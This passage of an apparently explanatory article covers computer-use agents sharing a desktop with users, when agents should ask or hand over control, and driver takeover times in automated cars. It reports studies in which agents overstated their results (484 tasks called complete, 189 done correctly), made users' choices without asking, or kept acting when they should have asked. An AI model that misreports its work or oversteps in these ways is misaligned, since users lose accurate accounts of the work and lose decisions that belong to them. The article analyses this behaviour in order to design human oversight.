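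Background input also fails in some cases. On web pages, the driver's right-clicks arrive as left-clicks. Blender, games and apps built with the Unity engine accept only events from the shared stream, so the driver has to bring them to the front and the user's pointer jumps. Apple has never documented the SkyLight functions that Cua relies on, so any update could change them. An app that is supposed to leave the pointer free should therefore test whether it still can.

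Where possible, Cua's driver operates the button through the accessibility interface instead of using coordinates. This interface exists so that screen readers and similar tools can use an app, and it works on a hidden window.

*Inside Windows computer-use* (Bonacci, 2026) explains that on Windows the driver can post messages to one window without disturbing the user, but that some programs ignore them. Clicks at a given coordinate in Chromium browsers and drags in some older kinds of app need the system's shared input queue, and may need the window in front. In these cases the driver returns an error instead of taking the foreground itself, and the agent's software must then ask for the foreground for that one action. This rule is useful because it lets the software first check whether the user is typing and, if so, wait.

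### What still collides

Even with separate pointers, the user and the agent can overwrite each other's work. Suppose a user opens a budget spreadsheet at 9:00 and changes one cell. At 9:01 the agent opens the same file in another program, and at 9:05 it saves a new column. If neither program locks the file or merges changes, the user's save at 9:10 erases the agent's column.

An agent in a separate Windows session can still collide with the user over files. With the user's permission, an agent in the workspace can read and write files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In the preview builds of December 2025, Microsoft let users choose for each agent whether to allow this always, ask every time or never allow it. Choosing "never" avoids the collision but also stops the agent from doing most useful work on those files.

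Two tabs in one browser normally share the same logins, so an agent that signs out of a shop in its own tab also signs out the user, and both may be adding items to the same basket. OpenAI advised Codex users to have the agent use a different browser from their own. The company has since moved computer use into the ChatGPT desktop app, and *Using your computer and browser* describes a choice between a built-in browser and the user's regular Chrome. The built-in browser is better for avoiding collisions. Chrome is more convenient when the task needs a site where the user is already signed in, but a collision there could do more damage.

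The user and the agent share a clipboard, which is easy to overlook. If the user copies a paragraph and the agent then copies a tracking number, the user may paste the tracking number into a letter instead. OpenWork has allowed agents to copy and paste without a prompt by default since version 0.18.65, although administrators can require approval. Software could reduce the problem by saving the clipboard before the agent uses it and restoring it afterwards, but the user would lose anything they copied in between. The agent can avoid the problem by typing text directly into the field, although this is slower.

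Keyboard focus causes the collisions that users are least likely to expect. An agent's click may open a new window in front of the user's work, and the next few letters the user types go to that window. If the new window is a dialog, pressing Return may confirm it. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email app that opens Chrome, even though the user has never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Claude's software can hide the Chrome window from the model, but it can't stop the link from opening.

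According to the guide, Claude "generally" waits while the user is typing, even though its own input goes to a background window. This may be partly because waiting lowers the chance that a new window appears in the middle of a word. But the wait isn't guaranteed, and a user who pauses for a few seconds to think may appear to have finished.

### A click based on an old screenshot

Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of a dialog with a Save button 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and starts planning a click on it. Two seconds later, the user drags the dialog 300 pixels to the right to read something behind it. One second after that, the agent still clicks 640 pixels from the left edge and hits whatever was under the dialog. If that is a file manager's Delete button, the click deletes a file.

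Software that only checks whether the user is active at that moment would miss this, because the user let go of the mouse well before 3 s. The right test compares two times. The agent should discard its planned action if

$$t_{\text{last user input}} > t_{\text{last screenshot}}.$$

Here the user's last input came at about 2 s, after the screenshot at 0 s, so the agent should drop the click and take a new screenshot. An agent working in the background could limit the test to input that affects its own window. Otherwise the user's activity in other windows would keep interrupting it.

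An application can run this test when each model response arrives or before each action. Both would catch the move at 2 s. They differ when the user steps in after a batch of actions has started. Suppose the model returns three actions, and the agent clicks in a text field at 3.0 s, types an address from 3.5 to 4.5 s, and presses Return at 5.0 s.

| User's first input | Check once per call, at 3.0 s | Check before each action |
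|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | Nothing runs | Nothing runs |
| 3.2 s | The typing and Return go ahead | Only the first click has run |
| 3.8 s | The rest of the typing and Return go ahead | The rest of the typing goes ahead, but Return doesn't |

Anthropic's typing action sends text to whatever has the keyboard focus at the time. If the user in the second row had clicked into a chat window at 3.2 s, an agent making one check per call would have typed a home address into the chat and then sent it.

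If the actions and the gaps between them last $d_1, \dots, d_n$ seconds, an agent that checks only once can keep acting for up to $d_1 + \dots + d_n$ seconds after the user steps in. Checking before each action reduces this to at most about the longest $d_i$. In the example, the worst case falls from 2 s to 1 s. The remaining 1 s is all typing, so the application can reduce it further by splitting the text into characters. If the address has 20 characters, a check before each one limits the overrun to about 0.05 s. The checks run locally and take almost no time compared with a model call, so there is little reason to make only one.

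The application also has to report skipped actions to the model. Anthropic's interface rejects a reply that leaves any action in the batch without a result. If an action fails, the application returns an error for it and a fixed message for each later action stating that it did not run. An application could handle the user's intervention the same way. The model would then have a record that the address was never entered, and wouldn't plan its next step as if it had been.

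Checking for user input doesn't catch changes the user didn't cause, such as a banner that loads late and pushes a button down the page. OpenAI's sample code checks whether a click is allowed before each action, and again inside the function that performs it, in case the page has changed in between. It tests whether the click point still lies inside the intended control. OpenWork's earlier design required the agent to look again whenever the window had moved or changed at all, so animations could hold it up. OpenAI's test ignores animations elsewhere on the page, but it would allow a click on a button that is still in the same place and now belongs to a different customer's order.

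A few milliseconds always remain between the last check and the click. Operating the button through the accessibility interface avoids the danger in the original example, because the command goes to the Save button rather than to a point on the screen. It does not help if the user has changed what the button will save.

### Stopping an action that has already begun

An agent that checks for user activity between actions must still handle any action in progress when the user steps in. It can abort it at once, finish it or try to undo it, and the best choice depends on which action it is.

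| Action in progress | Abort at once | Finish the step | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing an address | Half an address stays in the field | The user waits about a second | Clearing the field works if the user hasn't typed in it |
| Dragging a file to a folder | The mouse button may stay down | The file moves | The agent moves the file back |
| Submitting a payment | Nobody may know whether it went through | The payment goes through | The user needs a refund from the seller |

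Aborting gives the user control soonest, but the software has to leave the mouse and keyboard in a usable state. Anthropic's computer-use tool can hold a key down for up to 300 seconds. If the application stops without releasing a Ctrl key the agent was holding, the user's next "s" saves the document and the next "w" may close it. A stop routine should therefore release every key and button that the agent has pressed. Releasing the button during a drag drops the file wherever the pointer is, so the routine can press Esc first, which cancels the drag on most desktop systems.

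Finishing the step avoids many half-done states, but the step may be what the user wanted to prevent, such as the agent clicking "Send". The length of the step also matters, since finishing a click delays the user by a fraction of a second, while finishing a "wait" action could take five minutes.

The desktop version of Anthropic's Claude Code gives the user two ways to intervene. The stop button interrupts Claude immediately. If the user types a correction instead, Claude finishes the current action, then reads the correction and adjusts before the next step. This fits what users usually mean, since somebody who types "use the other address" wants the work to continue, and somebody who presses stop probably doesn't.

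Rolling back the agent's changes is the least dependable option. An app's undo command reverses the latest change in that app, which may be the user's after a takeover. Restoring an earlier copy of the file can erase all the edits the user has made since taking over. Neither method can reverse something that has already left the desktop, such as a sent email.

An interrupted submission is the hardest case. If the agent has clicked "Pay" and the user stops it before the confirmation page loads, the stop prevents further clicks but doesn't recall the request the browser has already sent. The user may still see the payment form, assume nothing happened and pay again. The application could help by listing what the agent did in the last few seconds and marking any actions whose results it never received.

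The most sensible default is probably to start no new action, stop typing or waiting immediately, and finish or cancel any drag to release the mouse button. The application should offer to undo changes but not undo them automatically, because the user may already be fixing them by hand.

A user can also lose work after a takeover that goes smoothly. A Windows 365 session ends if the agent sends no request for 30 minutes, and Microsoft then resets the machine, erasing any unsaved work. Only the agent's requests restart the timer, so a person who takes over and spends 40 minutes on a long form may lose it even while typing. To prevent this, the developer has to keep sending small requests on the agent's behalf, such as one for the screen size.

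The agent can also lose work. In the Windows agent workspace, a user who shuts down the PC may get a warning that someone else (the agent) is still using it and could lose unsaved work.

### Locked machines and people who aren't the user

All of these designs assume that the person at the keyboard is the user. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (May 2026) reported on a feature for which this assumption isn't safe. The owner starts a task from another device, such as a phone, while the Mac is locked at home or in an office, so anyone who touches it might be a colleague, a child or a thief.

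According to OpenAI, Codex can use apps on a locked Mac if the owner enables a feature that installs a plug-in in the Mac's unlocking process. When Codex needs an app, the plug-in checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task and then briefly unlocks the Mac. Codex covers every display so that people nearby can't read the screen. If it detects any input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until somebody unlocks it by hand.

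An agent that pauses on input leaves the controls of an unlocked desktop to whoever touches the mouse. On a locked Mac, a touch also takes the desktop away from the agent, but the person gets control only after proving who they are, normally with a password.

This makes false yields more disruptive. If a cat walks across the keyboard, the agent stops and the owner, who may be in another city, can't restart the work remotely. OpenAI evidently preferred that to the risk of a stranger taking over an unlocked computer with all the owner's accounts open. That's a reasonable choice, since a delayed task usually does less harm than a stolen account. OpenAI's newer guide to computer use in the ChatGPT app doesn't mention locked use, so the details may have changed.

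A similar distinction between stopping an agent and approving its actions would help on unlocked desktops. Anyone who can reach the keyboard can press a stop key, which is mostly harmless and sometimes valuable, just as anyone in a factory may press a robot's emergency stop. Approving a payment or telling the agent to continue is riskier, because a passer-by could do it while the user is away. An application could accept a stop from anybody but ask for a fingerprint or password before a risky approval, at least if the user has been away from the computer for a few minutes.

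## Deciding when an agent should hand over unasked

A stop key is useful only to someone who has noticed a problem. A user who leaves an agent to book a flight may not find out about a wrong date until the confirmation email arrives. To prevent this, the agent has to check with the user before it pays, without being asked. But an agent that checks before every click saves the user hardly any work.

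### Continue, ask or hand over

Before each action, an agent can continue, ask the user something or hand over the controls. Asking works when the agent needs only an answer from the user, such as permission to pay or a preference for an aisle seat, and can then carry out the step itself. A handover is for steps the agent can't or mustn't do. Google's sample instructions, for example, tell the model to ask the user to take over if it is stuck in a loop. A handover takes more effort from the user than a question, because they have to work out what the agent has done so far and then do the step themselves.

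Whether an agent proceeds after approval also depends on what it asked. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages and purchases, and distinguished requests for permission from requests for a missing fact. In one follow-up, every question from a model got the same reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model then acted in 117 of 120 cases when it had simply asked for permission, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing. An application that offers only "Approve" and "Deny" buttons will therefore often leave the agent without the answer it needs.

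### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the agent's next action has a probability $p$ of being a mistake, the mistake would cost $C$, and interrupting the user costs $c$. The agent should interrupt when

$$pC > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{C}.$$

The table applies the rule to two steps in booking a flight, with illustrative numbers. An interruption takes 15 seconds, which is worth about 10 cents to a user who values an hour at $24.

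| | Clicking a "nonstop" filter | Buying a non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 20% | 2% |
| Cost of a mistake | $0.07 (ten seconds to undo) | $150 |
| Expected cost of continuing | $0.014 | $3.00 |
| Cost of interrupting | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Better choice | Continue | Interrupt |

The agent should make the filter click without asking, even though the click is ten times as likely to be wrong as the ticket purchase, because a wrong click would be less trouble for the user than a question. For the ticket, the agent should ask if its chance of error is above $c/C$, which is about 1 in 1,500. It's doubtful that any model can estimate its own error rate that precisely, so a rule to ask before every purchase is a good approximation.

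How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether the user can undo it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, points out that an operation can be undone only if it preserves whatever is needed to reverse it. The interface can't add undo afterwards, so developers have to find out which actions are reversible before they let an agent take them.

The rule also assumes that a user who is asked will catch the mistake. If the user catches it only with probability $q$, the condition becomes $pqC > c$. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) warns that repeated security prompts can lead users to approve requests without checking them. If $q$ fell to 0.1, asking about the ticket would still be worthwhile, because the expected saving of 30 cents exceeds the 10-cent cost of asking, but the user would miss nine in ten wrong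 bookings. Needless questions about filters therefore take up the user's time and also make the user less likely to read the question about the ticket.

This way of deciding is much older than today's agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability $g$ that the user wanted this help. The expected value of acting was

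$$g\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-g)\,u(\text{act, unwanted}),$$

where $u$ is the value of each outcome to the user. Similar formulas gave the value of asking and of doing nothing. Choosing the best of the three produced two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the upper one. The thresholds could also vary with the user's situation. Unwanted help is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should need a higher probability before it acts.

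### Fixed rules for sensitive actions

The simplest trigger is a list of actions that always need the user. Google's Gemini models have seven built-in policy categories, including payments, messages, new accounts and legal terms. When an action falls into one of them, the model's response can require the application to get the user's confirmation. Developers can switch some policies off, although the model may still require confirmation.

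Under Google's sample instructions, the model should fill in the whole form first and ask the user just before the final, irreversible click. Mistakes are easy to fix until then, and the user can check the recipient and the amount together, with a single interruption.

Even with a fixed rule, the system must recognise when the rule applies. Clicking "Send" and clicking a filter are the same mouse action. Google uses an internal safety system to classify each proposed action, but it can make mistakes. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) describes a stricter design for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Every call to a chosen tool, such as one that sends email, would pause until a person approved it, whatever the agent's instructions. The design was still in development in September. It should work well for single-purpose tools, but would help less with an agent that does everything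 through one general mouse tool, because a person would have to approve every click.

A rule can also trigger a handover after repeated failure. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a vision model to compare the screen before and after each action, and paused the agent after more than eight consecutive errors. This stops an agent that keeps clicking a dead button, but not one that buys the wrong ticket on its first attempt.

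### The model's own judgement

Developers can instead leave the decision to the model. In a preview feature of Copilot Studio, a computer-use agent emails a designated reviewer when it needs confirmation or more information. The reviewer answers by email or in the product, and the agent continues from the paused step. If nobody answers before a deadline, the run stops. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for office software, but not for a car that needs its driver to take over at speed.

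Microsoft warns customers not to treat these requests as a fail-safe. The model may ask for information it shouldn't have, so Microsoft tells reviewers not to reply with passwords or card numbers. Microsoft's FAQ adds that its own evaluations found the feature generally works as expected. That may be good enough for an ambiguous invoice number, but "generally" falls far short of the 1 in 1,500 in the ticket example.

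Pochampally's results support the warning. Most of the scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a thumbnail to the Trash or delete it permanently. Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible. But they asked less often when doing the task themselves than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but ended only 4.2% of its own attempts with a question to the user.

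The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The scenarios were invented, and three computer science students supplied the human answers. Even so, the result is a reason to test agents while they work rather than ask them what they would do. Three of the models got 97% to 100% of decisions right when a written policy determined the answer, so developers who know which actions need approval should write the rule down.

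Other tests from autumn 2026 also found agents that carry on when they shouldn't:

- In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, even the best result covered only 44.3% of the details that an agent could get only by asking.
- *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) found that agents often kept going when their instructions contradicted each other or the screen.
- In *MemU-Bench* (2026), letting a Qwen3.5 model ask the user for clues raised its success rate from 13.6% to 39.0%, but its interaction efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.62. A memory method called AppMem did better on both measures, at 52.5% and 0.90, which suggests that an agent with a good memory could avoid some questions.

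### Morae and choices that belong to the user

An agent can complete a task without any error and still make a choice that the user would have wanted to make. In *Morae* (2025), Peng, Li and colleagues gave four blind and low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete but had done only 189 correctly. In another 182, the user's request had left something open and the agent decided without asking, such as by picking one of several equally cheap sparkling waters. Interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in 95% of these cases. They could hardly have used a stop button to object to a choice they didn't know about. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind users of desktop agents wanted the agent to ask before important clicks.

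Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at these points. At every step the underlying model, GPT-4o, writes itself questions about what the request leaves open and answers them. Morae then follows four rules:

1. If the task still needs a critical action, such as sorting the drinks by price, do that first.
2. If the choice is open and Morae has enough detail for the user to decide, pause and show the options.
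3. If the choice is open but details are missing, gather them.
4. If nothing is open, continue.

The order matters. An agent that asked about flavours before sorting might offer drinks that weren't the cheapest.

The researchers compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, a commercial browser agent, on 128 tasks that needed a pause and 128 that didn't. A task that needed a pause counted as a success only if the agent paused at exactly the right step.

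| | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success overall | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae's small overall lead depends on the even split between tasks that need a pause and tasks that don't. On these figures, it beats Operator only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, 182 of the 484 tasks that the agent reported as complete (38%) involved an open choice, so the two agents would have been about level. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or too early.

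In a study with ten blind and low-vision people, participants completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator. With Morae, they made more choices that matched their preferences but took longer, averaging 129 seconds per task compared with 87. Morae also gave sound cues for each action, and participants found its results easier to check with a screen reader, so pausing may not explain the whole difference.

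One participant was happy to let the agent work alone but thought others might want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, and pausing when the score passes a threshold that depends on the user and the task. Payment dialogs would get a lower threshold than scrolling, as the cost rule recommends.

### Predicting when a user would step in

In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise between stopping to ask and continuing. Their browser extension highlights the agent's next action, explains it, and carries it out after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and let it resume. On 27 web tasks, an agent running GPT-4o completed 48% alone and 95% with a person's help, with the person doing 15.2% of the steps. People working without the agent completed 89%. However,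 the participants were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well. CowPilot also continues when the user doesn't respond, so it keeps acting even if the user has stepped away.

A program that could predict when a user would step in might remove the user's need to watch the agent. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected a dataset called CowCorpus to train one. It records 20 people using CowPilot on 400 web tasks. Each person did the same ten standard tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and ten of their own choice. The participants were all between 20 and 30 years old and familiar with AI agents.

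They stepped in for three main reasons:

- The agent had made an error, for instance by clicking the wrong element or repeating a useless action.
- The agent's choice didn't match what they wanted. Sometimes it had ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. Sometimes the user had never stated the preference, and thought of a toothpaste brand only after seeing what the agent was about to buy.
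- The page was too difficult for the agent, or they expected a mistake that they couldn't undo.

A fixed list of sensitive actions would miss many of these cases, since clicking the wrong menu is neither a payment nor a message.

The paper's figures for how many steps people took are inconsistent. It reports a total of 1,476, but also averages of 1.6 per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task, which imply about 500 steps across the 200 tasks of each kind. The agent's total of 2,748 steps roughly matches its averages, so the human total is probably wrong or counts something different.

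The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they gave control back:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did a lot, but regularly alternated with the agent.
- Hands-off users hardly ever stepped in.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively and earlier, and consistently returned control.

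The researchers chose the number of groups, and the 20 participants average five per group. The styles are a useful description of these participants, but establishing them as general types would require a larger sample.

For the prediction task, a model receives the history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and predicts whether the user will step in. Most steps need no intervention, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. The paper therefore adds a Perfect Timing Score for each intervention:

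$$\text{PTS} = \frac{\sigma\!\left(I - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\right)}{\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is how many steps too early each false alarm came. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. One false alarm two steps early lowers this to 0.75, and one four steps early lowers it to 0.14. As written, the formula gives 0.68 to a model that never asks, but the paper reports 0 for that strategy. Presumably the actual calculation gives no credit for a missed intervention.

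The test set has 251 steps, of which about 37 are interventions. The counts below follow from the paper's reported rates.

| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Step accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.000 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 0.681 | 0.293 |
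| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 0.681 | 0.262 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.303 |

The fine-tuned Gemma model is the best of these predictors, but its step accuracy only equals that of never asking. Its timing score is barely higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's. With 37 interventions, one more well-timed prediction raises the score by about 0.03 on average, three times the gap between the two models. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% compares the fine-tuned models with their untrained versions, and untrained Gemma was easy to beat because it asked on about 88% of steps.

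Fine-tuning mainly reduced Gemma's false alarms. Claude correctly predicted four more interventions than fine-tuned Gemma but raised 47 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra correct prediction. Under the cost rule, that trade-off is well worth making when the agent is buying non-refundable tickets, but not when it is clicking filters. A predictor trained only on when people step in doesn't learn how serious each mistake would be.

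Huq and colleagues also trained separate versions of the predictor for different user styles. Each version generally did best on its own group, except the one for takeover users, whose data contained only 11 intervention steps. The researchers then built PlowPilot, which adds the predictor to CowPilot and prompts the user only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people tried it, four of the original participants and 12 new ones, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot.

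The study can't establish the paper's claim that the whole gain came from predicting interventions. Most of the 16 participants had never used CowPilot, and no group used a version that interrupted equally rarely but at random moments. The best general model predicted only 8 of 37 interventions, so participants may simply have liked not having to watch every step.

Another weakness of training on past interventions is that people don't step in when they haven't noticed a problem. A predictor trained on the interventions of participants in Morae's field study would have learned not to flag the sparkling water. For now, predictors seem best suited to reversible steps where a missed handover does little harm and users differ in how much they want to be asked. For payments and other irreversible steps, a fixed rule is safer.

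## Giving a driver enough time to take over

A computer-use agent can pause until its user approves a payment, but a car on a motorway keeps moving after it issues a takeover request. At 120 km/h, it travels 33 metres every second. The request therefore has to come early enough for the driver to stop reading, look up, work out what is happening and steer. The time needed depends much more on the slowest drivers than on the average one.

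### From the request to stable driving

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while the driver reads on a tablet, and it detects that roadworks have closed its lane. The times are illustrative, except the last, which comes from an experiment described below.

| Time | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car sounds a chime and flashes a message | 0 m |
| 0.8 s | The driver looks up | 27 m |
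| 1.8 s | The driver has put the tablet down and reaches the wheel | 60 m |
| 2.2 s | The driver's foot reaches the brake pedal | 73 m |
| 2.7 s | The driver turns the wheel | 90 m |
| 5 s | The driver has checked the mirrors and noticed a van alongside | 167 m |
| 35 s | The car's position in the lane has settled | 1,170 m |

The takeover time here is 2.7 s, measured to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025). Some studies measure only until the driver is ready to steer, which gives a shorter time for the same driver.

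A driver can make a quick first input before understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position hardly varied between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Understanding the scene takes longer in heavier traffic. In the example, the driver who steers left at 2.7 s may hit the van, but the experiment would still record a fast takeover.

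*Transition to manual* (2014), a driving simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, measured how long drivers take to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. The car gave up control either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the handover had come at a regular interval. That may be because they expected it, but the other drivers had also just been looking away, so the study can't show whether surprise or distraction made their steering less steady.

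### What 129 studies measured

The largest set of measurements is in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with a mean of 2.72 s. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took them 0.87 s.

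The researchers analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. This gives the best evidence of cause, but each comparison drew on only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they looked for correlations across all 520 averages. This uses more data but makes causes harder to separate, because, for instance, studies with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants. Third, they fitted a statistical model to all the averages that allowed for differences between studies.

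The table shows the differences from the direct comparisons and the model. A positive number means a slower takeover.

| Change in conditions | Direct comparison | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not included |
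| Sound in the request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |

The direct comparisons for sound and vibration use a purely visual request as the baseline. Those two comparisons and the one for traffic each rest on five or fewer studies, so the model's smaller figures may be more realistic.

The model predicts the logarithm of the takeover time, so its effects multiply. Its baseline is 2.15 s for a driver doing a visual task with free hands, who gets an urgent request with sound and has no other traffic to consider. Setting $h = 1$ if the driver is holding a device and $r = 1$ if other road users matter gives

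$$T = 2.15\,e^{0.231h + 0.182r}.$$

With both, the prediction is 3.25 s.

Holding a device probably delays drivers so much because they have to put it down and move an arm to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover request might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to switch off a film on its own display, but the car can't switch off one on a handheld phone, which delays the driver more.

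The overall average may be misleading because many participants had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through more than one condition, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time. A car owner who gets a first request to take over after three uneventful months may be much slower than a participant who had one ten minutes earlier.

Age had no clear effect on takeover time, even though some experiments compared drivers of about 20 with drivers of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may become less absorbed in other tasks or take over sooner out of caution. The studies included few drivers over 80, so the result may not apply to them.

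### What simulators cannot measure

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to respond quickly. They also know that something will happen during the experiment, which makes them quicker to respond. Nobody can work out the net effect of these two biases from simulator data alone. Simulators are more reliable for showing the direction of an effect, such as phones slowing people down, than for measuring response times in seconds.

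Takeovers in real cars can look much faster. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers and calculate an overall mean of 1.14 s, with manufacturers' averages ranging from 0.83 s to 3.10 s. These drivers were probably mostly staff testing the cars, who would have been watching the road and looking out for faults. If so, their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film could take over.

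The averages also leave out the most important cases, including participants who never responded and so have no takeover time. Laboratories rarely test drivers who are drunk or have been asleep for twenty minutes. The few studies that asked drivers to close their eyes, which is not the same as sleeping, found that takeovers took 1.19 s longer than with alert drivers.

### Why more time leads to slower takeovers

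Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found the averages below for the four most common time budgets. The last column shows the time left over, which Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Mean buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
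| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given four more seconds of warning took 1.9 s longer on average to take over, which still left them with an extra 2.1 s. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the wheel, as a careful driver should. In that case, a longer takeover time is a sign that the handover is going well.

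Part of the pattern may come from how experiments work. If the car will hit an obstacle after 3 s, nobody can record a takeover time of 5 s. The slowest participants crash or drop out of the average, which makes drivers with short budgets look faster than they are.

Rushed drivers also tend to drive worse. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. An engineer who shortens the warning to reduce takeover time could therefore make the car more dangerous.

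A car can also ask the driver to take over too early. In the research that Liang and colleagues reviewed, longer time budgets led to steadier driving and fewer accidents, but the benefit levelled off. A driver who looks up at a very early request and sees an open road may take it for a false alarm and go back to reading. Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation and leave a little time to spare.

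An adaptive budget is attractive but difficult to get right, because the car has to predict how long a particular driver will take each time. If it predicts 4 s, allows 5 s and the driver needs 8 s, the buffer is −3 s. The buffer has to cover the prediction error, which could be large for a rarely used system. Liang and colleagues propose a hypothesis about how budget, takeover time and performance are related, but it still needs testing. Earlier reviews gave fixed figures. According to one, less than 7 s is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 s is adequate.

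### Designing for the slowest drivers

A car that allows the average takeover time will fail a large share of its drivers. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers close together and a few taking far longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the mean is 3 s and the standard deviation is 1.5 s. The parameters of the bell curve are then

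$$\sigma^2 = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1.5^2}{3^2}\right) = 0.223, \qquad \mu = \ln 3 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} = 0.987,$$

and the time by which a share $q$ of drivers have responded is $e^{\mu + \sigma z_q}$, where $z_q$ is the matching point on a standard bell curve. For 99% of drivers, $z_q = 2.326$ and the time is 8.1 s.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
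| 50% | 2.7 s | 89 m |
| 95% | 5.8 s | 195 m |
| 99% | 8.1 s | 268 m |
| 99.9% | 11.6 s | 385 m |

Three seconds would be too short for 41% of these drivers. With 10 s, about 0.3% would still not have responded, or roughly 2,700 in a million requests. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put fewer than two in a million response times above 10 s, so an engineer who assumed that distribution would underestimate the failures more than a thousandfold.

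The driver also needs room to act after responding. Braking from 120 km/h at 6 m/s² takes another 93 m, so for a driver with a 99th-percentile response time, the car would have to give the warning about 360 m before a stationary obstacle.

Conditions that slow the average driver tend to slow the slowest drivers more. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a higher mean takeover time usually also had a higher standard deviation (correlation 0.82). If holding a phone raised the mean in the example to 4 s and the standard deviation to 2 s, the share of drivers needing more than 10 s would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

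The example isn't suitable for setting a real time budget. Its standard deviation is an assumption about how much individual drivers vary, whereas the 1.45 s that Zhang and colleagues report is the spread between the averages of different experiments. They also warn that their data can't establish a safe budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. No reasonable budget is long enough for that driver, so the car needs to check that someone is available to take over and have a fallback if no one is.

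### Telling whether the driver is available

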